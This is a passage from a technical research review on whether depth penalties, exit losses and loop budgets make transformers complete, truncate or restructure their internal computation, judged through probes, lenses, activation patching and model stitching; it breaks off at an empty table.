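Cosine similarity can also miss large changes. In the earlier example of a state with two values of 500 and 5,118 values of about 1, replacing all the small values with unrelated ones would leave a cosine similarity of 0.99, even if the small values held all the network's information about the answer. Shan and colleagues tried using the cosine similarity between layers to decide when to exit, but the results were unacceptable even with carefully tuned thresholds.

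### A price on depth

Of these studies, only Pavlova and colleagues charge the model for using layers. Before applying the charge, they trained each model to exit where its predictions were already close to its final ones. The probability of exiting at layer k, for a token that has not exited yet, had the target

s_k = 2 · (1 − σ(c · D_k))

where D_k is the divergence between the prediction at layer k and the final prediction, and c controls how strict the rule is. If the two predictions are identical, D_k is 0 and the target is 1. They computed D_k by applying the model's own output matrix to layer k. A token whose answer was present at layer 15 in another format therefore got little encouragement to exit there.

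They tested this stage on a 28-layer reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. With c at 1, 47% of tokens exited early, mostly at layers 20 to 25, and the model skipped 6.4% of the layers. With c at 0.25, it skipped 22.4%, but its coherence, as rated by GPT-5 on a scale from 1 to 10, fell to 1.1, compared with 8.9 for the original model.

The reinforcement learning stage trained Qwen3-4B on questions about what characters in a story believe, with a penalty of λ = 1.5 on the average exit layer. Over 380 steps, the average share of layers in use fell from 98% to about 95%, and to 90% in some of the five runs. Pavlova and colleagues report that the model consistently dropped the last layer and used even fewer layers for some easy tokens, such as "-talk" in "walkie-talkie".

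Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, and the exits are five layers apart. If the last exit comes after layer 35, a model that always took it would use 97.2% of its layers. To bring the average down to 95%, about one token in six would have to exit at layer 30 instead.

This looks more like dropping the last layer than reorganizing the computation across layers. Dropping the last layer is the easiest way to reduce the compute penalty, because the exit heads can learn to do it without any change to the layers below. It also does little harm to the output if the last layer mainly sharpens a prediction the model has already made. But the result is weak evidence about the effect of a stronger penalty, because a model that keeps 95% of its layers is under almost no pressure to fit the same reasoning into fewer of them.

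Pavlova and colleagues did not probe the intermediate states, and the exit depths and word predictions they measured cannot distinguish a change in the format of those states from a change in their content. Mild restructuring therefore remains possible. A direct test would train linear probes for each character's beliefs, before and after reinforcement learning, to find the layer at which each belief becomes readable. If the beliefs became readable several layers earlier with the depth penalty, but not in a run without it, that would suggest that the model completes its computation earlier.

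### Less room for early exit in newer models

*The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* asks how well models released from 2023 to 2025 could exit early, mostly without special training. It scores each exit layer by

S^α · w^(1 − α)

and averages over the layers. Here w is the share of layers that the exit would skip, and S is the cosine similarity between the word scores at that layer and the final ones, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The constant α sets the balance between the two. Llama 2 7B scored 0.52, Llama 3 8B 0.46 and a Llama 3.3 model 0.44. The paper describes this as a declining trend and attributes it to newer models having fewer redundant layers.

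The trend has large exceptions. Qwen models improved from 0.36 to 0.41 to 0.51 over three generations, and GPT-OSS-20B, released in 2025, had the highest score at 0.59. The scale is also hard to interpret, because with α at one half, a 32-layer model whose intermediate word scores had zero similarity to the final ones would still get 0.47, about the same as Llama 3.

A second test, which is easier to interpret, uses an ideal rule that knows the final word scores in advance and lets each token exit once its current scores are similar enough to them. The similarity threshold is set to skip as many layers as possible while losing at most about five points of accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this skipped 2.1% of the layers in Llama 2 7B, 0.04% in Llama 3 8B, 0.6% in Qwen3-8B and 4.5% in GPT-OSS-20B. Shan and colleagues found a much earlier average ideal exit for the 7B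 Llama 2 chat model on the same problems, at layer 20.6 of 32, which would skip 36% of the layers. Both tests use the output head, but Shan and colleagues' test requires only the same top word, while the second test requires similar scores across the whole vocabulary.

Longer training seems to make middle layers harder for the output head to decode. In Pythia 12B, similarity to the final output rose steadily with depth early in training, but by the end of training it stayed low through the middle layers and rose only in the later ones. Elhoushi and colleagues found the same tendency when comparing Llama 2 with Llama 3, which was trained on several times as many tokens. LayerSkip training partly reversed this, raising the score of Llama 3 8B from 0.46 to 0.54.

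Low similarity at a middle layer may mean only that the output head cannot decode the results there. Hůla and colleagues, for example, could read sentiment from Llama 3.1 8B by layers 9 to 11. Low similarity is therefore useful to know about for anyone who wants to exit through the existing head, but it does not show that newer models finish their computation later.

A better test would fit a separate tuned lens to each model, as *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* does. Applying this test to the matched models from *LayerSkip* and *Don't Drop Dropout* would show how much of their early-exit advantage remains when the baseline also has a readout fitted to its own layers.

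## What do tasks with known intermediate steps show?

A lens on a language model shows how close each layer is to predicting the next word, but not which intermediate steps the model has completed. In some artificial tasks, every step has one known correct value, so a separate probe for each step can distinguish a network that has completed two of four steps by layer 20 from one that has completed none, even if neither has the answer yet. Sesodia and colleagues used such a task to compare networks trained with and without exit losses, so their experiment is the most direct evidence so far on whether these losses change the order or timing of a computation.

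### Hops along a permutation

Their puzzle links 16 nodes into a cycle in random order. The network reads the links in shuffled order, then a query that gives a start node and a number of hops, H. From node 3 with H = 4, the path might be 3 → 11 → 6 → 2 → 9. The answer is then 9, and the intermediate results are 11, 6 and 2. Training covers every H from 1 to 15 but never labels the intermediate nodes.

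The main networks all apply 32 layers. The *untied* ones have 32 different layers, like an ordinary transformer, while the looped ones reuse a smaller block, for example four layers eight times. For each hop and each layer, a linear probe predicts the node from the state at the last token before the answer. A hop counts as readable from the first layer where the probe's selectivity (its accuracy minus that of a probe trained on shuffled labels) reaches 0.5. Probes trained on shuffled labels never exceeded 19% accuracy, and chance is 6%, so this threshold corresponds to an accuracy of about 56% to 69% on the true labels.

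Some untied networks also had exit losses at layers 8, 16 and 24, computed through the shared output head with a total weight of 0.3. The table shows, for H = 4, the first layer at which each hop was readable. Each row is one training run.

| Network | Learning rate | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untied, final output only | 0.0003 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 100% |
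| Untied, final output only | 0.0003 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 | 100% |
| Untied, final output only | 0.0003 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 | 98% |
| Untied, exit losses | 0.001 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 28 | 86% |
| Untied, exit losses | 0.001 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 | 100% |

In the baselines, probes could read nothing before layer 25 except hop 1 in one run, and the remaining hops then became readable within a few layers. In the networks with exit losses, the hops became readable one after another, starting at layer 10 or 16. At layer 22, probes could read all three intermediate nodes in both exit-loss networks, but at most the first in the baselines.

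Taken at face value, this rules out truncation. It also counts against a change of format, because an affine map between two states would not stop a linear probe from finding a node. The pattern looks most like earlier completion, with the same nodes appearing in the same order but at earlier layers. The lead shrinks, though, from 8–11 layers at hop 2 to 2–7 layers at the answer. The exit losses seem to have spread the walk over more layers rather than shortened it. One plausible reason is that training includes short walks, so the head at layer 8 has a lower loss if one-hop answers are ready by then.

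### How solid is the comparison?

The exit-loss networks used a learning rate of 0.001, while the working baselines used 0.0003 because none of the five baselines solved the puzzle at the higher rate. Training with exit losses at 0.0003 would allow a comparison at the same rate. The looped networks provide a partial check, because they solved the puzzle at both rates. With the same seed, the hops and the answer became readable at layers 8, 11, 15 and 16 at the higher rate and at layers 7, 12, 16 and 20 at the lower one. The learning rate therefore had little effect on the intermediate hops in the looped networks, though an untied network might respond differently.

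Only two of the five exit-loss runs solved the puzzle, and Sesodia and colleagues probed only those two. Even if exit losses had no effect on timing, there would be a one in ten chance that these two runs had the earliest onsets of the five runs in the table.

The baselines and the exit-loss networks also used different splits of the probe data. Each prompt has five queries about the same permutation. For the baselines, all five went into either the training set or the test set, while for the exit-loss networks the same permutation could occur in both. This probably matters little. In one looped run probed with both splits, the onsets were 8, 11, 15 and 16 when each prompt's queries stayed together, and 8, 12, 16 and 16 with the looser split, where the probes read the state only after every fourth layer.

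A more serious problem is that the probes read only one position. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studies two kinds of looped network that follow a chain of relations between entities. In one kind, each loop updates the current entity at the position where the network gives its answer. In the other, each intermediate entity appears at the token of the relation that leads to it, so the computation moves along the sequence. A probe at the answer position would find every step in the first kind but could miss most of them in the second.

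The untied baseline might also do much of its computation at other token positions and collect the results at the probed position in its last layers. The links come before the query, so states at the link tokens cannot hold a path from a start node the network has not yet read. They could hold shortcuts, such as the node two links ahead, and states at the query tokens could hold the hops. The exit heads predict the answer from the last token before it, which is also the position the probes read, so exit losses train the network to have results there. These losses may have changed where the network keeps its intermediate results, perhaps without changing when it computes them. Probing every position in both networks would separate these explanations.

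Finally, none of these networks was penalized for computation, and none could halt, so the experiment provides evidence about exit losses but not about penalties on the number of steps.

### When the probe, the lens and the intervention disagree

Sesodia and colleagues also applied the logit lens after each loop of the looped networks. In one run with eight-hop questions, the head ranked the node of hop t highest after loop t, and that node's probability rose from 0.53 at hop 4 to 1.00 at hop 7. The head gave at most 0.10 to nodes the walk had already passed, although probes could still decode each of them for about two more loops. A lens can therefore show the current step while a probe also detects earlier ones.

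But the lens showed this sequence in only three of eight looped runs. In the others, it showed only the final answer, often only in the last loop, even though probes found the hops in most of those runs. Someone using only the lens would have concluded that most of these networks did not work step by step.

Probes can also fail to find intermediate steps. One looped network answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly, yet probes for hops 2 to 7 never reached the selectivity threshold. The network may have stored these hops in nonlinear form or at other positions, or it may have used a method that does not need them.

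Liang and colleagues show how a task can make intermediate results unnecessary. One of their tasks updates a number s by the rule s → (s · x + 1) mod M, with a new x at each step. If M is 50 and the next x is 10, s = 3 and s = 8 both lead to 31, because only the remainder of s after division by 5 matters. A network can therefore drop the exact value of s and still get the answer right. With M = 50, some of their networks generalized to longer problems even though the lens recovered the early values only weakly. A missing step is better evidence of a different algorithm if the task needs that step's exact value. Permutations avoid this problem because they never merge two nodes, but they still allow shortcuts that skip nodes.

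To test whether the looped networks use these states, Sesodia and colleagues used activation patching, which here meant copying states from one question, the donor, into the processing of another. The two questions had the same permutation but different start nodes. They replaced the states at the last token before the answer and at the answer's first digit, then let the remaining loops run. On six-hop questions, every answer changed to the donor's once they patched after loop 2 in two of three runs, and after loop 6 in the third.

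This shows that the copied states determine which path the network follows, but not that the network moves on from the donor's current node, because the states might also carry the donor's start node or final answer. A second test used a donor with a different permutation. If the donor has reached node 6 after two hops, a step-by-step network should take the remaining four hops from node 6 along its own links. This happened in at most 19% of cases in one run, where chance is about 6%, and no more often than chance in the other four. Sesodia and colleagues did not patch the untied networks, so there is no causal evidence about how exit losses changed the use of the hops.

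Liang and colleagues had more success with the same kind of test. In the network that keeps its current entity at the answer position, they copied a state from one example (the donor) into another (the recipient). This usually led to the entity given by applying the recipient's next relation to the donor's entity.

They also found states that the lens could read but the network could no longer use. In the network whose computation moves along the sequence, they copied an entity's state, just after the network had computed it, to later positions where the network should apply the next relation. The score for the correct next entity was 0.650. When they let the same state pass through more loops before copying it, the score fell to 0.038, although the lens still read the right entity in 96.9% of cases. Adding one fixed direction to the state restored the score to 0.698. The lens could therefore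 read the same result at layer 6 in a penalized network and its baseline even if only one of them could still use it.

### A tighter limit on loops

Limiting the number of loops is closer to a compute penalty than adding exit losses is. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers on sequences of rearrangements. In one task, each element is one of the 24 ways to reorder four objects, and the network must output the combined rearrangement at every position, so the correct result after each element is known. They measured how many more positions the network solves per loop when it has T loops for n elements.

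| Loops allowed | Speed needed to finish | Measured speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

The networks learned to solve positions just fast enough to finish within their loop budget. After eight loops, a network with a budget of n loops has solved about eight positions, while one with a budget of n/4 has solved about 32. Their states would differ at matched depth, but the matches in a cross-depth table should follow a line four times as steep, which indicates earlier completion. When Zhang and colleagues continued training networks that had been trained with n loops, but under a much tighter budget, the speed rose from 1.0 to 2.4 positions per loop. When they loosened the budget instead, it fell from 2.4 to 1.2.

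This resembles what Graves suspected about parity, that networks under time pressure process larger chunks at each step. But combining four elements in one pass through the block is a different operation from combining one, so finishing in fewer loops can involve changing what each loop computes. The faster networks also generalized worse to longer sequences. On sequences of 64 elements, twice the training length, networks trained with n loops solved 98% of the positions in sequence, while those trained with n/4 solved almost none, even with extra loops. On one other task, a tight budget produced networks that no longer advanced position by position.

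A fixed limit on loops still differs from a penalty on each loop. These networks had to finish within T loops and gained nothing by finishing sooner, whereas a penalized network could also stop before solving difficult inputs. In a related result from Sesodia and colleagues, looped networks with 16 loops took about one hop per loop in most runs, and those with four loops took several hops per loop. All of them applied 32 layers in total, so fewer loops did not mean less computation.

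Zhang and colleagues also show when comparing loops is uninformative. Once a looped network's state stops changing, skipping a loop has no effect and every later loop looks the same. In 50 networks, skipping a single loop never turned a correct answer into a wrong one, although the networks' ability to handle longer inputs ranged from none to perfect. Two networks should therefore be compared before either one's state stops changing.

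### Recurrent language models

The steps are harder to find in pretrained models. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter language model that reuses four layers. The researchers gave it short calculations such as 2 · 3 + 1 and made it answer without written reasoning. If the model worked step by step, the intermediate result, 6, should become likely before the answer, 7. But on 67 problems that the model solved, both rose quickly in the first loops, and the final answer ranked higher from the start. The order reversed briefly around loop 6 in most examples.

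The result depends heavily on the readout. With the logit lens, the fourth layer of the block gave unrelated words such as "friendships", but running the same state through the model's two closing layers first gave digits. For the first layer, the logit lens gave digits and adding the closing layers gave unrelated words. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that Lu and colleagues may have found so little partly because they trained no probes. Lu and colleagues also used "the" as their comparison token, which is a weak control because any digit might become more likely in response to an arithmetic question. A digit that plays no part in the calculation would be a better control.

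Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes at every layer of every loop in Huginn, Ouro and two other looped models. On multiple-choice science questions, probe accuracy broadly peaked in the middle of each loop, while logit-lens accuracy rose toward the end. In Ouro's later loops, logit-lens accuracy fell and then recovered. A fair comparison between looped networks therefore has to match both the number of loops and the layer within the loop.

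They also compared one of the models, Parcae, with a control of the same size that used its block only once. Within each loop of Parcae, the spread of attention over earlier tokens rose and fell roughly as it did over the control's whole depth. This comparison is useful, but two networks can spread their attention similarly while computing different things. Parcae was also under no pressure to stop early.

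### Earlier answers without any penalty

Ordinary fine-tuning can make answers readable at earlier layers. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used short family stories that require a model to combine 2 to 10 relations, such as "son" and "sister", to work out how two people are related. In several of the larger pretrained models, the answer could be read with the logit lens a few layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. These results partly disagree with those of Csordás and colleagues, who found no link between the number of steps and the depth used.

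They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models with a loss on the final answer alone. When they updated all the weights, family relations became readable much earlier in the network, especially in larger models, and longer chains took more layers. This happened without exit losses or a depth penalty, so a penalized model that starts from a pretrained one needs a control with the same fine-tuning but no penalty.

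When Curth and colleagues trained only LoRA adapters in the attention layers, answers became readable at about the same depth as in the original models. But patching showed that the models combined the relations differently, with the first relation in the story entering the final prediction substantially later. The networks would have looked closely matched from the lens curves alone. Pavlova and colleagues also trained their model through LoRA adapters, so their depth penalty could have caused a similar hidden change.

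### Networks that learn when to halt

No published study appears to have compared the intermediate steps of a network that learned to halt under a computation penalty with those of an otherwise identical network trained without the penalty. This includes the papers on ACT, PonderNet, Ouro and Mixture-of-Recursions, a language model that assigns each token its own number of loops.

In the closest comparison, Popescu and colleagues trained small looped transformers to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23 with up to ten operations, and scored the answer after every loop. Some networks had a learned halting gate whose target favored early loops, while others had the same preference built into fixed loss weights. With fixed weights and a simple confidence rule, the networks needed 1.4 loops on average to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 2.8 for the simplest gate and 3.6 for a larger one.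 In one pair of networks, accuracy after all six loops was 100% with fixed weights but only 76% with a gate, so stopping too soon cannot explain that gap.

Popescu and colleagues then froze the gated networks and trained new gates on them, which did not help. The same kind of gate worked well on the frozen fixed-weight networks. This is good evidence that learned halting changes the states as well as the stopping point. However, both kinds of network were trained with a loss at every loop, so there was no true baseline trained on the last loop alone. The value of every sub-expression is known in this task, but they did not probe for those values. The gated networks may have computed them later, in another format, or not at all.

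Probes on halting models have so far had other targets. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) uses a probe on a frozen Ouro model to decide when to stop. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a probe on looped models to predict whether the answer will be correct, with an AUROC of 0.758 against 0.515 for the model's own confidence. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) examines how small recurrent networks count down to a stop, but the input specifies when to stop, and the networks are not penalized for computation.

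*Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) compares halting models with a baseline that has no halting unit, at sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters. In a 370-million-parameter halting model with a strong preference for early stops, tokens ran 2.8 loops on average, and the loss was 0.022 bits per byte lower than the baseline's after the same number of loops. However, the baseline was also trained differently, with a random number of loops and gradients sent back through only four of them, compared with eight in the halting model. The comparison also covers only the loss, not the models' intermediate steps.

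Like ACT, some of their models predict from a weighted average of the states at different loops, so training never scores a single state by itself. Predicting from just one state raised the loss by about 0.2 bits per byte, which is most of the gap between their smallest and largest models. A logit lens at one loop would therefore make such a network look worse than a baseline whose output head was trained on single states.

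## What does a match or a mismatch establish about the algorithm?

If a penalized network and its baseline give the same intermediate predictions at every layer up to the exit, the natural conclusion is that the penalized network runs the baseline's computation and stops early. This assumes that the readout picks up everything the later layers use, and that the test inputs include some on which different computations would give different answers. Ordinary test data may contain no such inputs.

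### Parity and a cue

Suppose each input consists of two bits, a and b, and a cue c, all coded as +1 or −1. The correct answer is the parity a · b, and the cue always equals it in the training data. Both networks start from the state (a, b, c, 0). Layer 1 writes an answer into the fourth place, where the output head reads it. The baseline multiplies the two bits to get (a, b, c, a · b), while the penalized network copies the cue to get (a, b, c, c).

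As long as the cue agrees with the parity, these two states are the same four numbers. The affine error E is 0, and no readout of any kind can tell the networks apart, however many inputs of this kind we test. The difference appears only when the cue is broken:

| Readout after layer 1 | Cue agrees | Cue is random | Cue is reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens, baseline | 100% | 100% | 100% |
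| Logit lens, penalized network | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Linear probe, baseline | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Linear probe, penalized network | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The probe is fitted to the training data, where the last two numbers are always equal, so it weights them equally. When the cue is wrong, the two numbers cancel in the baseline's state and the probe's accuracy falls to chance, even though the baseline still answers every question correctly. Researchers who break a cue should therefore also check the network's own answers or refit the probe on the new inputs.

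Comparing whole states is a weak test even then. With a random cue, the best affine map from the penalized state recovers a, b and c but not ab, so E rises only to 0.25.

A depth penalty may make this problem more likely. A network can copy the cue with linear weights but needs a nonlinear step to compute the parity, so pressure to finish early favors the cue. On ordinary test data, a network that had switched to such a shortcut could look truncated, or just faster.

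Breaking a cue deliberately also requires knowing about it, and nobody has a full list of the cues in natural images or text. Test data from a different source will break some of them by accident, and interventions on the states can break others without new data.

### From a mismatch to restructuring

Diverging predictions have at least five explanations other than restructuring. Each can be controlled for, but any of the controls can miss something or remove a real difference.

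| Rival explanation | Control | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change of format | Fit a separate readout to each network | The readout may do some of the computation itself |
| Confidence | Fit a temperature for each network and layer | The temperature may hide missing evidence |
| Earlier completion | Compare layer k with every later baseline layer | A matching state may still lack one result |
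| Seed variation | Subtract the divergence between baselines | The baselines may use different algorithms |
| Unequal final accuracy | Compare the networks at equal accuracy | They may fail on different inputs |

Confidence is the least clear-cut of these, because it can depend on how much a network has computed. Suppose two independent clues each favor "yes", "no" and "maybe" in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. A network that has combined both gives 16 : 4 : 1, and a network that has used only one gives 4 : 2 : 1. Applying a temperature of ½ to the second network's prediction makes it identical to the first's, even though the second network has used only one clue. A single temperature can match the predictions this closely across inputs only if the clues usually agree, so it is worth checking inputs where they conflict.

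The control for seeds can fail in a similar way. Suppose half of all baselines compute the parity and half copy the cue, while every penalized network copies the cue. Let d be the divergence, on inputs with a broken cue, between a network that computes the parity and one that copies the cue. Two randomly chosen baselines then diverge by d/2 on average, and so do a penalized network and a baseline. The excess is zero, although the penalty has removed one of the two algorithms. Subtracting the average divergence within the two groups reveals the effect. The penalized networks don't differ from one another, so that average is d/4, and subtracting it from the d/2 between groups leaves d/4.

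Two networks with equal accuracy can also give different answers on many inputs. If each is right on 90% of inputs, they can disagree on up to 20% of them.

If a gap remains after all five controls and the penalized state matches no baseline layer, restructuring is the best explanation. This conclusion depends on allowing only affine maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under reasonable assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any neural network to any algorithm. They see no principled way to decide how complex a nonlinear map may be. A match found by making the map more flexible therefore doesn't rule out restructuring.

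### Is earlier completion a kind of restructuring?

One reason to treat a mismatch as a change in the algorithm is that the layers have changed. If layer 6 of the penalized network does what layer 10 does in the baseline, a monitor built for the baseline's layer 10 will no longer work at layer 10 of the penalized network. Doing more per layer can also require a different operation, as in the looped transformers that Zhang and colleagues trained on a tight loop budget.

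However, people usually identify an algorithm by its steps and their order, and running it faster doesn't make it a different one. Csordás and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model resembled a stretched-out version of a smaller one, and took this as a sign that the larger model was doing nothing new. It would be odd, then, to say that a network has learned a new algorithm when a penalty makes it resemble a compressed version of its baseline.

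Their other experiments suggest where an ordinary model could use fewer layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on what later layers computed and almost none on the processing of later tokens, though those layers still mattered for the current prediction. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token. If so, a penalty could shorten that refinement without changing the steps that build up the answer.

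I think earlier completion should be a separate outcome, counted only when the network skips none of the baseline's results. For example, on the path 3 → 11 → 6 → 2 → 9 from the permutation puzzle, a network that visits every node in half the layers has completed the same walk earlier. Another network might first work out where every pair of links leads and then go 3 → 6 → 9. It would be just as fast, but it would count as restructured because it would never hold 11 or 2 as its current node. The looped networks that Sesodia and colleagues gave only four loops seem closer to completing the same walk earlier, since they took several hops per loop.

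Finishing a computation at an earlier layer does not affect findings about which results a network computes or in what order, but it affects findings about a particular layer as much as restructuring the computation does.

### Copying states between inputs

Activation patching can distinguish the two networks in the parity example. If we replace the value of a before layer 1 with the value from a donor input where a has the opposite sign, the baseline's answer flips and the penalized network's answer stays the same. Both inputs can come from the training data, because the patch itself makes the cue disagree with the parity, which never happens in the data.

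If a penalized network is a truncated version of the baseline, copying the same intermediate result into both networks at the same layer should change their answers in the same way. A different response is good evidence against truncation, provided the copied result has the same content in both networks. The main weakness of this test is that the patched state may be unlike any that occurred in training, and this alone may cause a strange answer.

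Another test is to copy a truncated network's state at layer k into the baseline, after rotating it into the baseline's coordinates. If the two networks use the same algorithm, the baseline should be able to finish answering the question the truncated network was given. But a copied state can succeed just by pushing the output toward the right answer, so success alone doesn't show that the algorithms match.

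Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Current-Vector Selectivity in Cross-Model Residual Transfer*, designed a control to test whether a transferred vector works only by pushing the model toward the correct answer. They moved vectors between language models on tasks with two possible answers, and turned each vector to point toward the correct one. They then compared a story's own vector with one of the same length from another story with the same answer label. If only the push toward the correct answer matters, the two vectors should work equally well.

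The control gave different results for two groups of models on Moral Stories, a dataset of actions that follow or violate a norm. In a group with one Gemma, one Llama and one Qwen model, the odds of the right answer were almost seven times as high with a story's own vector as with the other story's. Accuracy was 93.5% with a story's own vector, 84.9% with the other story's, and 85.9% with none. In a group of three Qwen-based models, a generic push toward the right answer worked well, but a story's own vector did no better than another story's. Without the control, the effect of the generic push would have looked like a transfer of information about the story.

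On a story-completion task, the Qwen-based group did show a small advantage for a story's own vector, with the odds about 1.25 times higher, but accuracy did not improve. So the result of a transfer experiment on one task may not hold on another.

A test for truncation should use two donors with the same final answer but different intermediate results. If their states have different effects, the states carry information beyond the answer.

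Even perfect patching results don't single out one algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the parity of two bits. For each of two candidate algorithms, they looked for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate values. An assignment of neurons to values was perfect if changing a value in the algorithm and the matching neurons in the network always gave the same output in both. They found 159 perfect assignments, including some for each algorithm. They also found 85 parts of the network that could each compute the parity on their own. These had an average of more than 500 consistent interpretations as logic gates each.

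The problem grew with network size. Fewer than 2% of networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, so richer tasks may leave fewer to choose from. These networks are tiny, and nobody can enumerate the possible explanations for a language model.

Finding the same algorithm in a penalized network and its baseline is weak evidence that they work the same way, because other algorithms may fit each network just as well. Making the same change in both networks and comparing their outputs is a better test, since it doesn't require identifying the algorithm.

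### Joining two networks

*Model stitching* runs the lower layers of one network, passes the state through a small trained map, and lets the upper layers of another network finish. With the penalized network below and the baseline above, the output is

joined(x) = B_(>m)(A · P_k(x) + c)

where B_(>m) stands for the baseline's layers after layer m. Both networks stay frozen, and only A and c are trained. Bansal and colleagues measure the *stitching penalty*, the joined network's error minus the error of the network that supplies the upper layers. They keep the map small so that it can align the states but not improve the model.

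Joining can reveal that a low-variance bit is missing even when its absence barely raises the affine error E, because the joined network gives wrong answers if the baseline's next layer needs that bit. A truncated network should join to its baseline at every layer up to the exit with almost no penalty. A failure to join is evidence against truncation only if the map was good enough, which we can check by joining two baselines in the same way.

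A match is much weaker evidence than a mismatch. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one image network to classify plain patches of color and another to classify grayscale handwritten digits, which it did with 99.0% accuracy. They then used a trained map to join the lower layers of the color network to the upper layers of the digit network. They trained and tested this map on color patches, which contained no digits, yet the joined network reached 100% accuracy at every layer where they tried it.

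One experiment even replaced the lower network with random noise. It used ten classes, each made of 6,000 points scattered around a random vector, and these points also joined to a digit network with no loss of accuracy.

Simple geometry explains much of this. If the state has at least nine dimensions, a single affine map can send ten cluster centers in general position to any ten targets. The map can therefore send each class to a place where the upper layers already give the desired label. This works whenever the classes are well separated, regardless of the computation that separated them.

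This is a particular problem for early-exit networks, because exit losses reward early layers for separating the classes. A penalized network could join smoothly to the baseline at layer 4 just because its answer is already present at that layer. In the parity example, the joined network would classify all the training data correctly but perform at chance once the cue became random.

Successful joining is also weak evidence that two layers correspond in depth. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that in small residual image networks, a state from a late layer could often be fed into a much earlier layer of another network with high accuracy. They suspect that the map produces a state that differs from the one the upper layers normally receive but happens to give similar results.

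Joining the two networks in both directions may help to separate truncation from earlier completion. Suppose the penalized network has done by layer 3 what the baseline does by layer 5. Its layer 3 state may work well as input to the baseline's layer 4, which would then start from a more complete state than usual. In the other direction, the penalized network's layer 4 would receive a state that lacks two layers of work, so the joined network should do worse. A truncated network should join well both ways. The test has to use layers below the exit, since the layers above it may be poorly trained in the penalized network.

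The training target for the map also matters. It can be the true labels, the upper network's predictions, or the upper network's states. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) compared these targets on image networks. One network had learned from images in which a colored pixel revealed the class, and another from normal images. When the map was trained on ordinary data, every target made the two networks look similar in deep layers.

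They then changed the images used to train the map. They started each image as random noise and adjusted it until the lower network gave almost the same state as for a real photo. Such an image can differ from the photo in any way that doesn't affect the lower network's state. If the upper network uses those differences, it gives different predictions for images that share one state, and no map can reproduce them all. When they trained the map on these images to match the upper network's predictions or states, agreement for the pixel-based network quickly fell to chance. It fell much less for an ordinary network with a different seed.

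This is an improvement, but it would miss the difference in the parity example. The penalized state there still contains a and b, although the network doesn't use them, so no two inputs share a state. Transformer states can easily contain such unused information. The method gave similar results on vision transformers, so the problem may be limited in practice. However, Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers and had no independent measure of how similar two networks are.

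### Removing the directions a lens relies on

A lens might base its predictions on features that the network itself ignores. Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens for this by erasing directions from the state. To erase a direction v, they replaced the state's component along v with its average over the data. They preferred the average to zero because a network may rely on a component that is always large, even if it says nothing about the input. The influence of v on a function f, such as the lens, is then

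influence(v) = average of KL(f(h) ‖ f(h with v erased))

They searched for the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. Next they erased each direction from the network's own state, ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in the final output.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the network was 0.89. No direction strongly influenced the lens but had little effect on the network. The network was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, and even directions that hardly affected the lens changed the network's output by at least 0.002 bits.

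A second check tested whether the lens and the network respond in the same way to a change in the state. In Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the state's components along those directions with the components from another input, chosen at random. They then compared the change in the lens's prediction with the change in the final prediction. The two changes were more alike at later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

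These results are good evidence that the tuned lens reads features the network uses. They are weaker evidence that it reads all of them, because the search ranks directions by their effect on the lens. A high correlation also gives no evidence of how the network computed those features.

Both models were trained in the ordinary way, and the correlation could be lower in an early-exit network. If exit losses have added a second copy of the answer, erasing that copy would change the lens's prediction but hardly affect the final output. I would therefore repeat the check in both networks and measure the effect at the penalized network's usual exit as well as at its last layer.

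Erasure also allows a direct comparison of the two networks. In the parity example, erasing the cue before layer 1 reduces the penalized network to chance and leaves the baseline unaffected, while erasing *a* does the reverse. A truncated network should depend on the same features as its baseline at each layer, once a shared rotation aligns the directions.

When intervening on a direction has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Belrose and colleagues could remove any single layer of Pythia 6.9B except the first with almost no increase in loss, but this doesn't mean the other 31 layers do nothing. When an intervention has an effect, a random direction of the same size is a useful control. Liang and colleagues used this control after disrupting how a looped network selects its next step. Adding back a direction they had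 identified raised accuracy from 9.4% to 93.8%, while adding a random direction left it at 9.4%.

### From observed patterns to conclusions

The table assumes that the networks have comparable training and that differences between seeds are known.

| Observed pattern | Supported conclusion | Next test |
| --- | --- | --- |
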